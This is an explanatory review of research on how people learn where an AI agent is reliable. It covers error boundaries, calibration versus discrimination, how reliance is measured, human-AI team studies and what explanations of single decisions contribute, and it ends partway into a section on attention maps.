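# Competence Models of AI Agents: How People Learn Where an Agent Is Reliable, and What Explanations Contribute

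## What a competence model is and how its accuracy is measured

A competence model is a representation of where an AI agent succeeds and where it fails. The agent may be a classifier for medical scans, a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. Each produces answers, recommendations or actions that a person can use or refuse. An agent's competence is how likely it is to succeed at a given kind of task under given conditions, so one number seldom describes it. For example, a system that recognises pedestrians well by day may do it badly on a rainy night. People who work with an agent need some idea of these differences because they often can't check an output without doing the whole task themselves. Researchers study how people form this idea, how accurate it is, and whether practice, explanations, error records or a lesson beforehand improve it.

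A hypothetical agent handles two types of case, A and B. It is right on 95% of type A cases and 50% of type B cases. Two thirds of all cases are type A, so the agent is right 80% of the time overall. A person working alone is right on 70% of each type. On each case, the person sees the agent's answer and either accepts it or overrides it with their own.

| What the person does | Share of final answers that are right |
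|---|---|
| Never accepts | 70% |
| Always accepts | 80% |
| Accepts only on type A | 86.7% |
| Accepts only on type B | 63.3% |

Accepting only on type A beats both the agent alone and the person alone, which researchers call complementarity. Someone who mixes up the two types does worse than they would without the agent. The agent and the person's skill are the same in every row.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

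People misjudged when to rely on machines long before today's AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of decades of work on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, begins with two kinds of failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Earlier researchers called these failures misuse and disuse, while AI researchers mostly use the terms overreliance (accepting the agent when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

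Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's actual use of the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, available time, the effort of switching the automation on and the operator's confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator can trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

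Their goal was appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do, and they recognized that matching on average is not enough. Trust should also change when capability changes, which they call resolution, and it should be tied to particular functions and times, which they call specificity. In the example, a person whose trust is 80% in every case has the right average but no specificity.

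### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave the idea a formal shape that later papers have taken over. Call the agent $h$, an input $x$ and the agent's output $h(x)$. The agent's error boundary is a function

$$f:(x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\}$$

which returns true where the output is the correct action for that input and false where it is not. The person carries an approximation of it,

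$$m: x' \to \{T, F\}$$

which marks the inputs on which the person trusts the agent to be right. A person's mental model of an agent is wider than $m$, since it takes in any belief about how the agent behaves, including how it works inside. Bansal and colleagues separate the question of how a system works from the question of when it errs, and $m$ answers only the latter.

The prime on $x'$ marks the features the person can see, which may differ from those the agent uses. A doctor may know something that the electronic record doesn't show, such as that a patient does not take their medicines, while the agent may have recent test results that the doctor hasn't looked at. If the agent's errors depend on something outside $x'$, no $m$ can reproduce $f$. For example, every error on type B might fall on scans from one faulty machine. Then $f$ is perfectly sharp, but a person who sees only "type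 B" finds the agent right half the time and can't tell when.

An error boundary differs from a decision boundary, which divides the inputs that the agent labels one way from those it labels another. For a skin-cancer classifier, the decision boundary runs between "melanoma" and "benign", and the classifier makes errors on both sides of it. Someone could therefore predict every label the classifier will give without knowing which labels are wrong.

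A model that returns only true or false is also rather crude. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) objects that Bansal and colleagues' definition leaves out one kind of error, in which the agent is over- or underconfident. The objection is fair against the definition as written, but Bansal and colleagues also allow for a richer $m$ that returns a probability and takes the agent's output and confidence as further arguments. That version avoids most of the problem, because a person who knows that the agent is right half the time on type B can largely ignore the confidence it displays there.

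### Who holds the model

A person, a separate algorithm, or the agent itself can hold a competence model of the agent. Bansal and colleagues, who went on to test how people learn $m$ by playing a game for money, point out that people have few interactions to learn from and limited memory. A separate algorithm can learn the model from the agent's record of right and wrong outputs. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz did this in 2018 with decision trees that predict where a system will err, to help its developers debug it.

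Two programmes of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, correspond roughly to the two holders of a competence model, the person and the agent. Explainable AI, which began in 2017, funded systems that give people reasons for their outputs, partly so that users could tell when to trust them. In January 2019 the agency announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), in which the agent itself was to assess how well it would do and tell its human partner. The announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times; the other reports 99%, on fewer than 100 occasions. If the 99% comes from those occasions alone, it rests on one error at most, so a useful competence model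 has to include some indication of how much evidence supports it. The programme has since ended, and DARPA's *CAML* page describes its aim as building systems that know their learned abilities, the conditions under which they learned them and the situations where their strategies apply.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a person has watched the example agent long enough to know its overall accuracy exactly, and they answer "80%" when asked about any case. They are perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, because the agent is right on 80% of the cases where they say 80%. But they can't tell from this when to override the agent. Since 80% is better than their own 70%, their best course is to accept everything, and they miss the further 6.7 points they could gain by overriding the agent on type B.

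They lack discrimination, the ability to tell the cases the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy* (the shared title is a coincidence), draw the distinction for an agent's confidence in its own answers, but their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), works just as well for a person's confidence in the agent. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In machine learning, AUC usually measures something different, how well a classifier separates positive from negative labels. If confidence follows bell curves of equal spread for right and wrong answers, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, then $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

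Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Someone who says 95% for type A and 50% for type B is equally well calibrated and has an AUC of about 0.81. A person who sees only the type can't score higher, because half the type B answers are right and that person can't tell them from the wrong ones.

Calibration still matters, but a person can decide well with inaccurate estimates. Someone who is 70% accurate and believes the agent is 75% accurate on A and 65% on B has both of the agent's rates badly wrong, but still makes the best choice on both, because the true rates are also above 70% on A and below it on B. If the person instead believes 90% on A and 75% on B, the AUC is again 0.81, but the person never overrides the agent. To decide well when to accept or override, a person has to rank the cases in roughly the right order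 and put the cutoff between accepting and overriding in the right place.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers note that rescaling an agent's confidence scores after training can often correct its calibration, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the architecture or the training. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for language models' confidence in their answers to realistic factual questions. To show how limited this discrimination is, it gives the example of a model that errs on 25% of questions. Reducing that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of the correct ones.

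### Measuring what a person knows

The most direct test is to show people a case and ask whether the agent will get it right. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed participants an image with its true label and asked them to predict whether an image classifier would label it correctly.

The percentage of correct predictions, the obvious score for such a test, can be badly misleading. With the example agent, a person who predicts "right" every time scores 80%. A person who predicts "right" on type A and "wrong" on type B scores 95% on A and 50% on B, which is also 80% overall. Only the second person knows anything about where the agent fails, and acting on that knowledge adds 6.7 points. Asking for a probability on each case avoids this problem because the experimenter can then compute calibration and AUC separately. *What Large Language Models Know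 and What People Think They Know* (2024) does this for people's confidence in a language model's answers and compares both measures with those for the model's own confidence.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) shows another weakness of case-by-case prediction. If there are two possible answers and participants can see the agent's answer, knowing that the agent is wrong is the same as knowing the correct answer. A good score may therefore come from skill at the task rather than knowledge of the agent. Glasgow and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants the true label.

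Some studies ask people to predict what the agent will do next, which tests their understanding of its behaviour but not of its errors. Different measures of a mental model can still give different results. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), participants who used redesigned explanations of a game-playing agent showed a better understanding of the concepts behind its behaviour than participants who used the original explanations, but they predicted its moves no better, and possibly worse.

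Researchers can also ask people about types of task instead of single cases. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) worked with agents that answer questions about pictures. One of their agents was right on 81% of questions about actions, 71% about attributes such as colour, 64% about objects and 46% about counting. Participants saw 100 trials in blocks of four, one question of each type, and after each block they ranked the four by how well the agent had done. The measure is the correlation between these rankings and the true order.

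A ranking directly tests whether people can discriminate between types, and it is easy to give even for people who are bad with percentages. However, it omits the accuracy levels, so "95% on A, 50% on B" and "90% on A, 75% on B" give the same ranking but lead to opposite decisions on type B. It also doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. Alipour and colleagues' stronger agent scored 88% on actions, 87% on attributes and 72% on objects. Swapping actions and attributes hardly matters, but a rank correlation penalizes it as much as swapping attributes and objects.

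Estimates of accuracy supply the missing levels. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI agent had got right. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. Their guesses came to differ by topic, but even at the end their guesses for the AI agents stayed too close to the overall average, too low for the strong topics and too high for the weak ones. A single question about overall accuracy would have missed this. The experimenter still chooses the topics, though, so a weakness that cuts across them, such as one on questions with a negation, doesn't show up in the answers.

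Asking people what kinds of errors an agent makes takes less effort, and can show that many don't know. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels, with help from an AI assistant. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Of the 33 users whose assistant was tuned towards one kind of error, 21 thought it made both kinds equally.

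The remaining approach is to observe which of the agent's answers people accept, without asking them any questions. This measures what ultimately matters, but many trials can't be used. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one can't infer reliance when the person's first answer already agrees with the agent's. With two possible answers and independent errors, the person and the example agent agree on 62% of cases. In the remaining cases, the agent is either right or wrong, and the person either switches to its answer or doesn't. These four outcomes give two rates. Relative AI-reliance is how often the person takes the agent's advice when it would help, and relative self-reliance is how often they resist it when it would hurt.

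Counting outcomes this way treats bad luck as bad judgement. Someone who accepts only type A answers still accepts some wrong answers and rejects every correct type B answer, but no better policy exists for a person who sees only the type. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines the reliance level as the probability of following the agent when the person and the agent disagree, and splits any shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from relying on the wrong cases, called discrimination loss. Someone who accepts two thirds of the example agent's answers at random is right in 76.7% of cases. If acceptance is counted over all cases for simplicity, the best policy also accepts two thirds of the answers, so the whole ten-point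 shortfall is discrimination loss.

However, the split describes behaviour and can mislead about beliefs. The person who knows only that the agent is right 80% of the time, and so accepts everything, lacks knowledge of types A and B. Yet their shortfall of 6.7 points counts wholly as reliance loss, because a person who accepts everything never picks the wrong cases to accept. Conversely, a surgeon who knows an agent's weak spots exactly will still override it everywhere if they wrongly believe their own judgement is always better. A person may also behave well without any mental model of the agent, by following a confidence score on the screen. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) acknowledges that it observed how people's trust showed in their behaviour and did not measure their mental models directly.

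### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction fall short

Many evaluations of explanations ask users how helpful they found them, or how much they trust the agent. Alipour and colleagues object that these ratings do not capture how users see the agent's competence across the whole domain. In the example, a person who believes "80% everywhere" and one who believes "95% on A, 50% on B" can both tick "I mostly trust this system" and be equally pleased with it. A higher rating after an explanation doesn't show that the user's competence model has become more accurate either, because trust can rise as much on the cases the agent gets wrong as on those it gets right.

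Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured how little a general trust questionnaire reflects the quality of the predictions people see. They showed 418 people in the UK a skin-cancer classifier's outputs on one of five sets of 15 cases, which differed in prediction quality. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variance in case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% of the variance in scores on a 30-item trust scale.

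For each case, participants rated trust, trustworthiness and the prediction's likely accuracy on separate sliders. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, and Ventura and colleagues doubt that participants reliably told the concepts apart, even with a bonus for accurate estimates. An accuracy estimate may therefore measure trust instead, and the safest check is whether it is lower for the cases the agent gets wrong.

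## How people learn where an agent fails by working with it

Someone who uses an agent regularly can learn its error boundary without being told. The person sees a case and the agent's answer, accepts or overrides it, finds out what was right, and revises their belief about where the agent errs. The hard part is deciding which other cases one observation applies to. An error on a blurred scan taken at night might come from the blur, the darkness, the combination, or something the person can't see.

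Accepting an agent's answer usually exposes its errors, but overriding it may also leave a person unable to tell whether the agent was right. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that those patients can be put on a costly outpatient programme. If the doctor enrols a patient the classifier predicted would stay well, and the patient does stay well, the doctor can't tell whether the classifier was right or the programme prevented a readmission. A person who distrusts an agent too widely therefore gets few chances to discover the mistake.

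### A game about the agent's errors

Bansal and colleagues studied this learning in isolation using CAJA, an open-source game platform set on an assembly line. Players decide whether each passing object is defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or click a Compute button to get the right answer. The rule for which objects are defective is random, so players can't improve at the task itself and can earn more only by learning when Marvin errs.

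Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$ on some kind of object, accepting pays on average when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.8.$$

More generally, with a gain $g$ and a loss $l$, the break-even point is $l/(g+l)$. A player who knows only that Marvin is right 80% of the time gains nothing by accepting everything.

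Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each condition and removed the quarter with the lowest scores to filter out spam, leaving about 19 per condition. The filter probably also removed honest workers who never found the pattern, so the results likely overstate how well people learn.

Workers learned on average. Their regret, the gap between their reward and that of a player who knows Marvin's error boundary perfectly, shrank over the rounds. It was largest in early rounds and in rounds where Marvin was wrong.

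One worker's record shows how this happened. The objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong on all small circles and nothing else. After accepting a wrong answer on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue circles and lost money on them. Eventually she learned to override those too, but then she again accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle. After that she overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour and played optimally. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

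Her early belief was over-fitted, since it missed some of the cases where Marvin errs. An over-general belief, such as "Marvin errs on small objects", takes in too many. The two mistakes have different prices. Suppose each feature has two values and all eight kinds of object are equally common, so that Marvin is right 75% of the time:

| Where the player thinks Marvin errs | Average earnings per round |
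|---|---|
| Nowhere | −1 cent |
| Small red circles (over-fitted) | 1 cent |
| All small objects (over-general) | 2 cents |
| Small circles (correct) | 3 cents |

Accepting one wrong answer costs as much as four needless overrides, so a player would do better to start by distrusting Marvin in a broad range of cases and then narrow that range. This worker did the opposite. A player can narrow the range because Compute gives the right answer, which the player can compare with Marvin's. The doctor using the readmission classifier often can't make that comparison.

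Forty-five rounds is also a lot to learn one simple pattern in a world with three features. In the skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, participants did not become better calibrated over 15 cases.

### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

Two equally accurate agents can be very different to work with if people can learn to expect the errors of only one. Bansal and colleagues varied the parsimony and stochasticity of the error boundary and the dimensionality of the task.

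An error boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description. Bansal and colleagues describe errors with logical formulas built from literals, which are single conditions such as "age = old". A conjunction joins literals with "and", and a formula can join several conjunctions with "or". Their example is a model that errs on older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure. Describing these errors takes two conjunctions of two literals each, so the boundary is less parsimonious than that of a model that errs only on the older group.

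In the game, teams earned more when one conjunction described Marvin's errors (for example, red and square) than when two did (red and square, or small and circle). This makes sense because players have fewer patterns to consider with one conjunction. Three two-valued features give 12 possible conjunctions of two literals, but 66 possible pairs of those conjunctions. Because some features may be more noticeable than others, different workers received equivalent formulas with different features and values.

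Adding literals to the conjunction had the opposite effect, raising teams' scores for a given number of features. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. For example, "small red circles" takes more words than "small circles" but covers fewer kinds of object, so a formula's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to learn.

Scores generally fell as dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case, increased. Moving from three two-valued features to five raises the number of two-literal conjunctions from 12 to 40, and most of the new ones involve features unrelated to Marvin's errors. An extra input can therefore make an agent more accurate but its errors harder for people to predict.

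Stochasticity is how imperfectly the pattern separates errors from successes. If a readmission classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and no one else, its error boundary is non-stochastic. If it is right about 10% of those patients, the boundary is more stochastic. Bansal and colleagues list three causes. A model may use a simpler rule even though that rule gets some cases near the decision boundary wrong. The person may not see the features that separate the agent's errors from its successes, as with the type B scans from a faulty machine. Or the outcome may depend on things that no available feature captures.

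They tested four combinations of error rates inside and outside the pattern. The payoffs give the average result of accepting Marvin's answer in each:

| Errors inside the pattern | Errors outside it | Accepting inside | Accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

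In every row, the best policy is to override the agent inside the pattern and accept its answer outside it. In the three conditions with errors only inside the pattern, the share of workers who decided correctly rose over time towards 100%, although more noise made learning harder. In the fourth condition, the share stayed near 50%.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn a boundary with errors on both sides. That is plausible, but the fourth condition also gives workers much less reason to accept Marvin's advice. Outside the pattern, Marvin is right 85% of the time, only slightly above the break-even point of 80%. A worker would need about 200 observations outside the pattern before the observed rate was likely to be two standard errors above 80%. Even a worker who had found the pattern could reasonably decline to risk 16 cents for an average gain of one cent. We can't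 tell from the workers' choices whether they were being cautious or had failed to learn the boundary.

Developers could use these properties when choosing between models. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate model may be the better choice if people can learn its errors more easily. But the properties can conflict, because a simpler boundary may also be noisier. A tool that records and summarises the errors a person has seen might help them cope with a more complex boundary.

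Their evidence comes from an artificial game with a handful of features, and few other studies are available for comparison. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update makes the learned model wrong

A competence model that took dozens of rounds to learn can become wrong when the developer replaces the agent. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion paper from the same year, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that a more accurate new version can reduce a team's performance when it fails on cases that the old version got right.

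Their measure of backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

The assembly line shows how improving an agent can do harm. Suppose the eight kinds of object are again equally common, and a worker has learned to override the old Marvin on small circles and earns 3 cents a round. The developer can replace this Marvin, which is right 75% of the time, with either of two versions that are right 87.5% of the time. One errs only on small red circles, and the other errs only on large red squares.

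| | Errs on small red circles | Errs on large red squares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Compatibility with the old version | 100% | 83.3% |
| Earnings with the old belief | 3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Earnings once she relearns the errors | 3.5 cents | 3.5 cents |

With the first version, her old habits do no harm, and she can gradually learn that Marvin is now reliable on small blue circles. With the second, she loses 16 cents on each large red square because she has learned to trust Marvin on them. She also keeps computing the answers for small circles herself, although Marvin no longer makes mistakes there. Her earnings fall by more than 80% even though Marvin's error rate has halved.

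The harm is temporary if she keeps playing and receives clear feedback. It matters more where errors are rare or have serious consequences, or where the developer updates the agent faster than people can relearn it. To limit the harm, Bansal and colleagues added a compatibility term to the training objective that penalises new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system. A developer who protects the old correct answers may have to accept lower accuracy than an unconstrained update would achieve.

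### What people assume before they have evidence

The workers in the game had no particular reason to expect Marvin to be good at red objects or bad at blue ones. People usually bring expectations to an agent, and these affect what they conclude from its errors. Kelly and colleagues measured such expectations in their trivia study, in which people guessed how many questions an AI agent or another person had got right. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the problems:

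$$\theta_{ij} = a_i - d_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_{ij}}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ability of person $i$ and $d_j$ is the difficulty of problem set $j$. Their difference $\theta_{ij}$ determines $p_{ij}$, an underlying chance of success, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The model converts $p_{ij}$, with some noise, into a score from 0 to 12.

In an ordinary test, researchers fit this model to real scores. Kelly and colleagues also fitted it to people's guesses of the agent's scores. Ability then represents how capable participant $i$ thinks the agent is, and difficulty represents how hard the participant thinks set $j$ is for the agent. A single guess of 10 out of 12 could mean that the participant thinks highly of the agent or that the questions looked easy. With guesses about many sets, researchers can estimate the two separately.

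About half of the participants judged an "AI system" and the rest judged another person, with a name such as Anna or Felix. Kelly and colleagues chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so that a difference in the guesses would reflect people's beliefs about AI. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate guesses.

Without feedback, people guessed that the AI had scored 3.0 points more than they had, compared with 0.8 points more for another person. Feedback brought their guesses closer to the truth over the first four to six sets, after which the guesses changed slowly. At the end, participants still guessed scores about 0.6 points higher for a high-accuracy AI than for an equally accurate human. For low-accuracy partners, the gap was about 0.2 points.

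Kelly and colleagues then asked whether people attribute one general ability to an agent or a separate ability for each topic. They fitted a model of each kind to the first 12 sets and used it to predict the guesses on the last four. Converted from log-likelihoods, the separate-abilities model gave participants' actual guesses about the AI a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability model and 7.7% for picking at random among the 13 possible scores. People do form a view of an agent's strengths and weaknesses, but accounting for it predicts their guesses only modestly better than a general impression alone.

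Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. Those with a low-accuracy AI lowered their guesses for all four topics after the first round, even though their guesses for mathematics and video games were already too low. They over-generalised across whole subjects, which could matter even more for language models because people use them for almost anything.

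A careful learner would pull their estimates for each topic somewhat towards the average, because by the last round participants had seen only three scores for each topic, or 36 questions. But limited evidence can't fully explain the pull, because participants perceived more separate abilities in the human partners than in the AI, even though they saw the same amount of evidence about both and the humans' abilities varied across topics in nearly the same way.

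People might also start from their own ability when judging an agent's. Kelly and colleagues compared a model in which participants judge a partner's ability relative to their own with one in which they judge the two independently. When participants received feedback, the relative model fitted better for human partners and the independent model fitted better for AI. The researchers infer that people rely less on their view of themselves when judging an AI. But the difference for AI was small, and without feedback the relative model fitted slightly better for AI.

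In the relative model, people credited a strong AI with an extra 1.72 units of ability on questions about cities, and an equally strong human with an extra 0.79. On questions where participants gave themselves an even chance, that would mean expecting the AI to get about 85% right and the human about 69%. The experiment ran in January 2023 with online workers. Expectations of AI may well have changed, but the method doesn't depend on them and would work equally well today.

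### Inferring a partner's competence from its suggestions

People also use an agent's record to decide how much weight to give its next suggestion. In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?* (Brockbank, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 244 people played a video game in which they placed a paddle on the edge of a circle to catch a ball. On each of 96 rounds, an artificial partner suggested a position, and the player could keep or change it. The player then saw where the ball went, so they could tell how accurate the suggestion was whether or not they had followed it.

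The reliable partner's suggestions typically missed the landing point by about 10 degrees, and following them would have caught the ball about 80% of the time. The unreliable partner's suggestions missed by about 48 degrees, and following them would have caught it about 20% of the time. A third partner improved in steps from the unreliable partner's level to the reliable partner's, and a fourth declined in steps from the higher level to the lower.

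The unreliable partner needed more correction, so simply comparing how often players corrected these partners would be misleading. Brockbank and colleagues therefore hid one critical round in every 12, in which every partner's suggestion was wrong by the same amount, about 16 degrees, which was enough to miss the ball. On these rounds, players corrected the reliable partner less often than the unreliable one, and by smaller amounts when they did, so they were considering more than the current suggestion.

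Relying more on a partner with a good record is sensible, even though it hurts on these rounds. Suppose a player's own guesses typically miss by 15 degrees, and the player's errors are independent of the partner's. The best weight for the partner's suggestion is then the player's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors, which is about 0.69 for the reliable partner and 0.09 for the unreliable one. A suggestion that is 16 degrees off would pull the player's choice about 11 degrees the wrong way if it came from the reliable partner, and less than 2 degrees if it came from the unreliable one. Some overreliance on a good agent is therefore a by-product of reasonable learning, and only knowledge of where the agent fails could remove it.

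The game can't show whether people would acquire that knowledge, because no partner was worse at some kinds of launch than at others. The partners differed in how large their errors were and how those errors changed over time.

Players were better at noticing decline than improvement. When asked how often they would intervene over another 96 rounds, players with the declining partner expected to intervene more often than they had before. Those with the improving partner expected no change, although their partner now performed as well as the reliable one.

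Players may also give more weight to early experience. In the critical rounds, they made smaller corrections to the declining partner than to the unreliable one, but treated the improving partner much as if it had been unreliable all along. Over the whole game, the improving and declining partners had gone through the same levels of competence in opposite order. Brockbank and colleagues say that extra weight on early rounds is possible but needs more work to confirm.

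### First impressions and the order of errors

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested the effect of the order in which people see a tool's strengths and weaknesses. They gave 110 students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for combinations of actions, objects and locations. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Some students saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first. Half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

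Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than students who saw its strengths first. Afterwards, however, they underestimated how accurately the tool recognised the things it was good at, and they were less confident in their estimates. The two groups' estimates for the tool's weak points did not differ significantly.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to overreliance, arguing that a good start made students too willing to accept the tool's answers. Their evidence for this is partly indirect. Among students who saw explanations, those who met the tool's strengths first reported using the explanations more. But the order had no significant effect on how long students took or how many searches they ran, and both might be expected to rise if a bad start made students check more for themselves. The effects were also modest, with order accounting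 for about 6% of the variance in mistakes and in estimates of the tool's strengths.

The order of errors seems to matter for reliance in other settings too. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors lowered people's reliance, while later errors lowered it only temporarily. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, early errors lowered trust among people who knew the subject, whereas novices adjusted their trust to what they saw. Experts may be quicker to recognise that an error is serious, which would make a bad first impression harder to repair.

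Even after a good first impression, the students had only a rough idea of the tool. When asked to predict whether it would match particular video frames to a search, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations made them more confident in these predictions but no more accurate.

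## What explanations of single decisions teach about competence

Each explanation in the cooking-video study covered a single answer, as most explanations in AI interfaces do. A readmission classifier might list the test results that raised a patient's predicted risk, and an image classifier might highlight the region that most influenced its answer. A competence model has to cover every case the person will meet, so it isn't obvious what an explanation of one case can contribute to it.

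An explanation of a single decision might expose a bad reason for it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts noticed this in an explanation of the whole model, but the same reason could appear in the explanation of a single low-risk prediction. A doctor who saw it there would have grounds to doubt that prediction and the model's predictions for other patients with asthma.

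An explanation might also let the person check the answer. If an AI recommends one of a maze's four exits and draws its path, the person can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. This shows whether the AI was right in only one case, but users of real systems often can't learn even that from the outcome.

Explanations of single decisions might show a pattern that carries over to other cases. Someone who looks at many explanations may notice that an agent highlights sensible parts of a picture when it names objects and scattered parts when it counts them. They can infer that it counts badly without knowing whether any particular count was right.

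A bad reason is only a clue, because an agent can be right for a bad reason or wrong for a plausible one. The clue's value depends on how much more often bad-looking reasons accompany wrong answers than right ones. Take the type B cases from the example in the first section, where the agent is right half the time and the person 70% of the time. Suppose the explanation looks bad for 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Then

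$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

The person can now tell right answers from wrong ones better than before. But type B answers with good-looking explanations are right only 67% of the time, while the person is right 70% of the time and should still override every type B answer. If the explanation looks bad for 80% of the wrong answers, the 67% rises to 80%. Accepting the type B answers with good-looking explanations then raises overall accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, provided the person's own accuracy doesn't vary with how the explanation looks. Explanations that look equally good for right and wrong answers don't help the person decide, however convincing they are.

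### Explanation as model reconciliation

Sometimes an agent's behaviour looks wrong only because the person has a false belief about the task or the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agent should then give the person information that corrects the belief, which they called model reconciliation. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to Markov decision processes, a standard way of describing a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

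The robot has a model $M^r$ of its task, which includes the probability of each result of each action and the reward for it. The person has a different model, $M^h$. An explanation is a set $\theta$ of facts from the robot's model, and communicating it has a cost $C(\theta)$. Write $M^h[\theta]$ for the person's model after those facts have replaced the corresponding beliefs. If $\pi^r$ is the robot's policy, meaning its choice of action in every state, the best explanation is

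$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} C(\theta) \quad \text{such that } \pi^r \text{ is optimal in } M^h[\theta].$$

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation complete if it meets the condition and minimally complete if no shorter explanation meets it. Telling the person everything always meets the condition but could easily overwhelm them.

Their example is a warehouse robot that carries packages to a chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it must also take fragile boxes, labelled #013, for a quality check. A new employee wonders why it sometimes makes a detour to the station. Which explanation helps him depends on what he has wrong or doesn't know. If he thinks the robot's battery is full, he needs to hear that it is low, and telling him that the station recharges batteries won't help. If he doesn't know what #013 means, he needs to hear that instead.

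When the robot has to explain only the path the employee has just watched, the condition is weaker. That path must have a probability above some small threshold under a policy that is optimal in his corrected model. The robot seldom has access to $M^h$, so Sreedharan and colleagues propose showing people various messages, asking them whether each of the robot's steps then makes sense, and training a simple model to predict their answers. This method relies on later users having much the same beliefs as the people who gave the answers.

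Reconciliation can leave large gaps in a competence model. In some cells, the warehouse robot has a 25% chance of slipping and staying where it was. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a robot that explains only what the user observed may never need to mention what it does when it slips. The employee could be fully satisfied with the explanation and still expect the robot to cross four such cells in four steps, though it has only a 32% chance of doing so. The definition also compares the person's model with the robot's model, not with the warehouse itself. If the robot's model wrongly marks a slippery cell as safe, a complete explanation may pass that mistake on to the employee.

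### Attention maps and the ranking of question types

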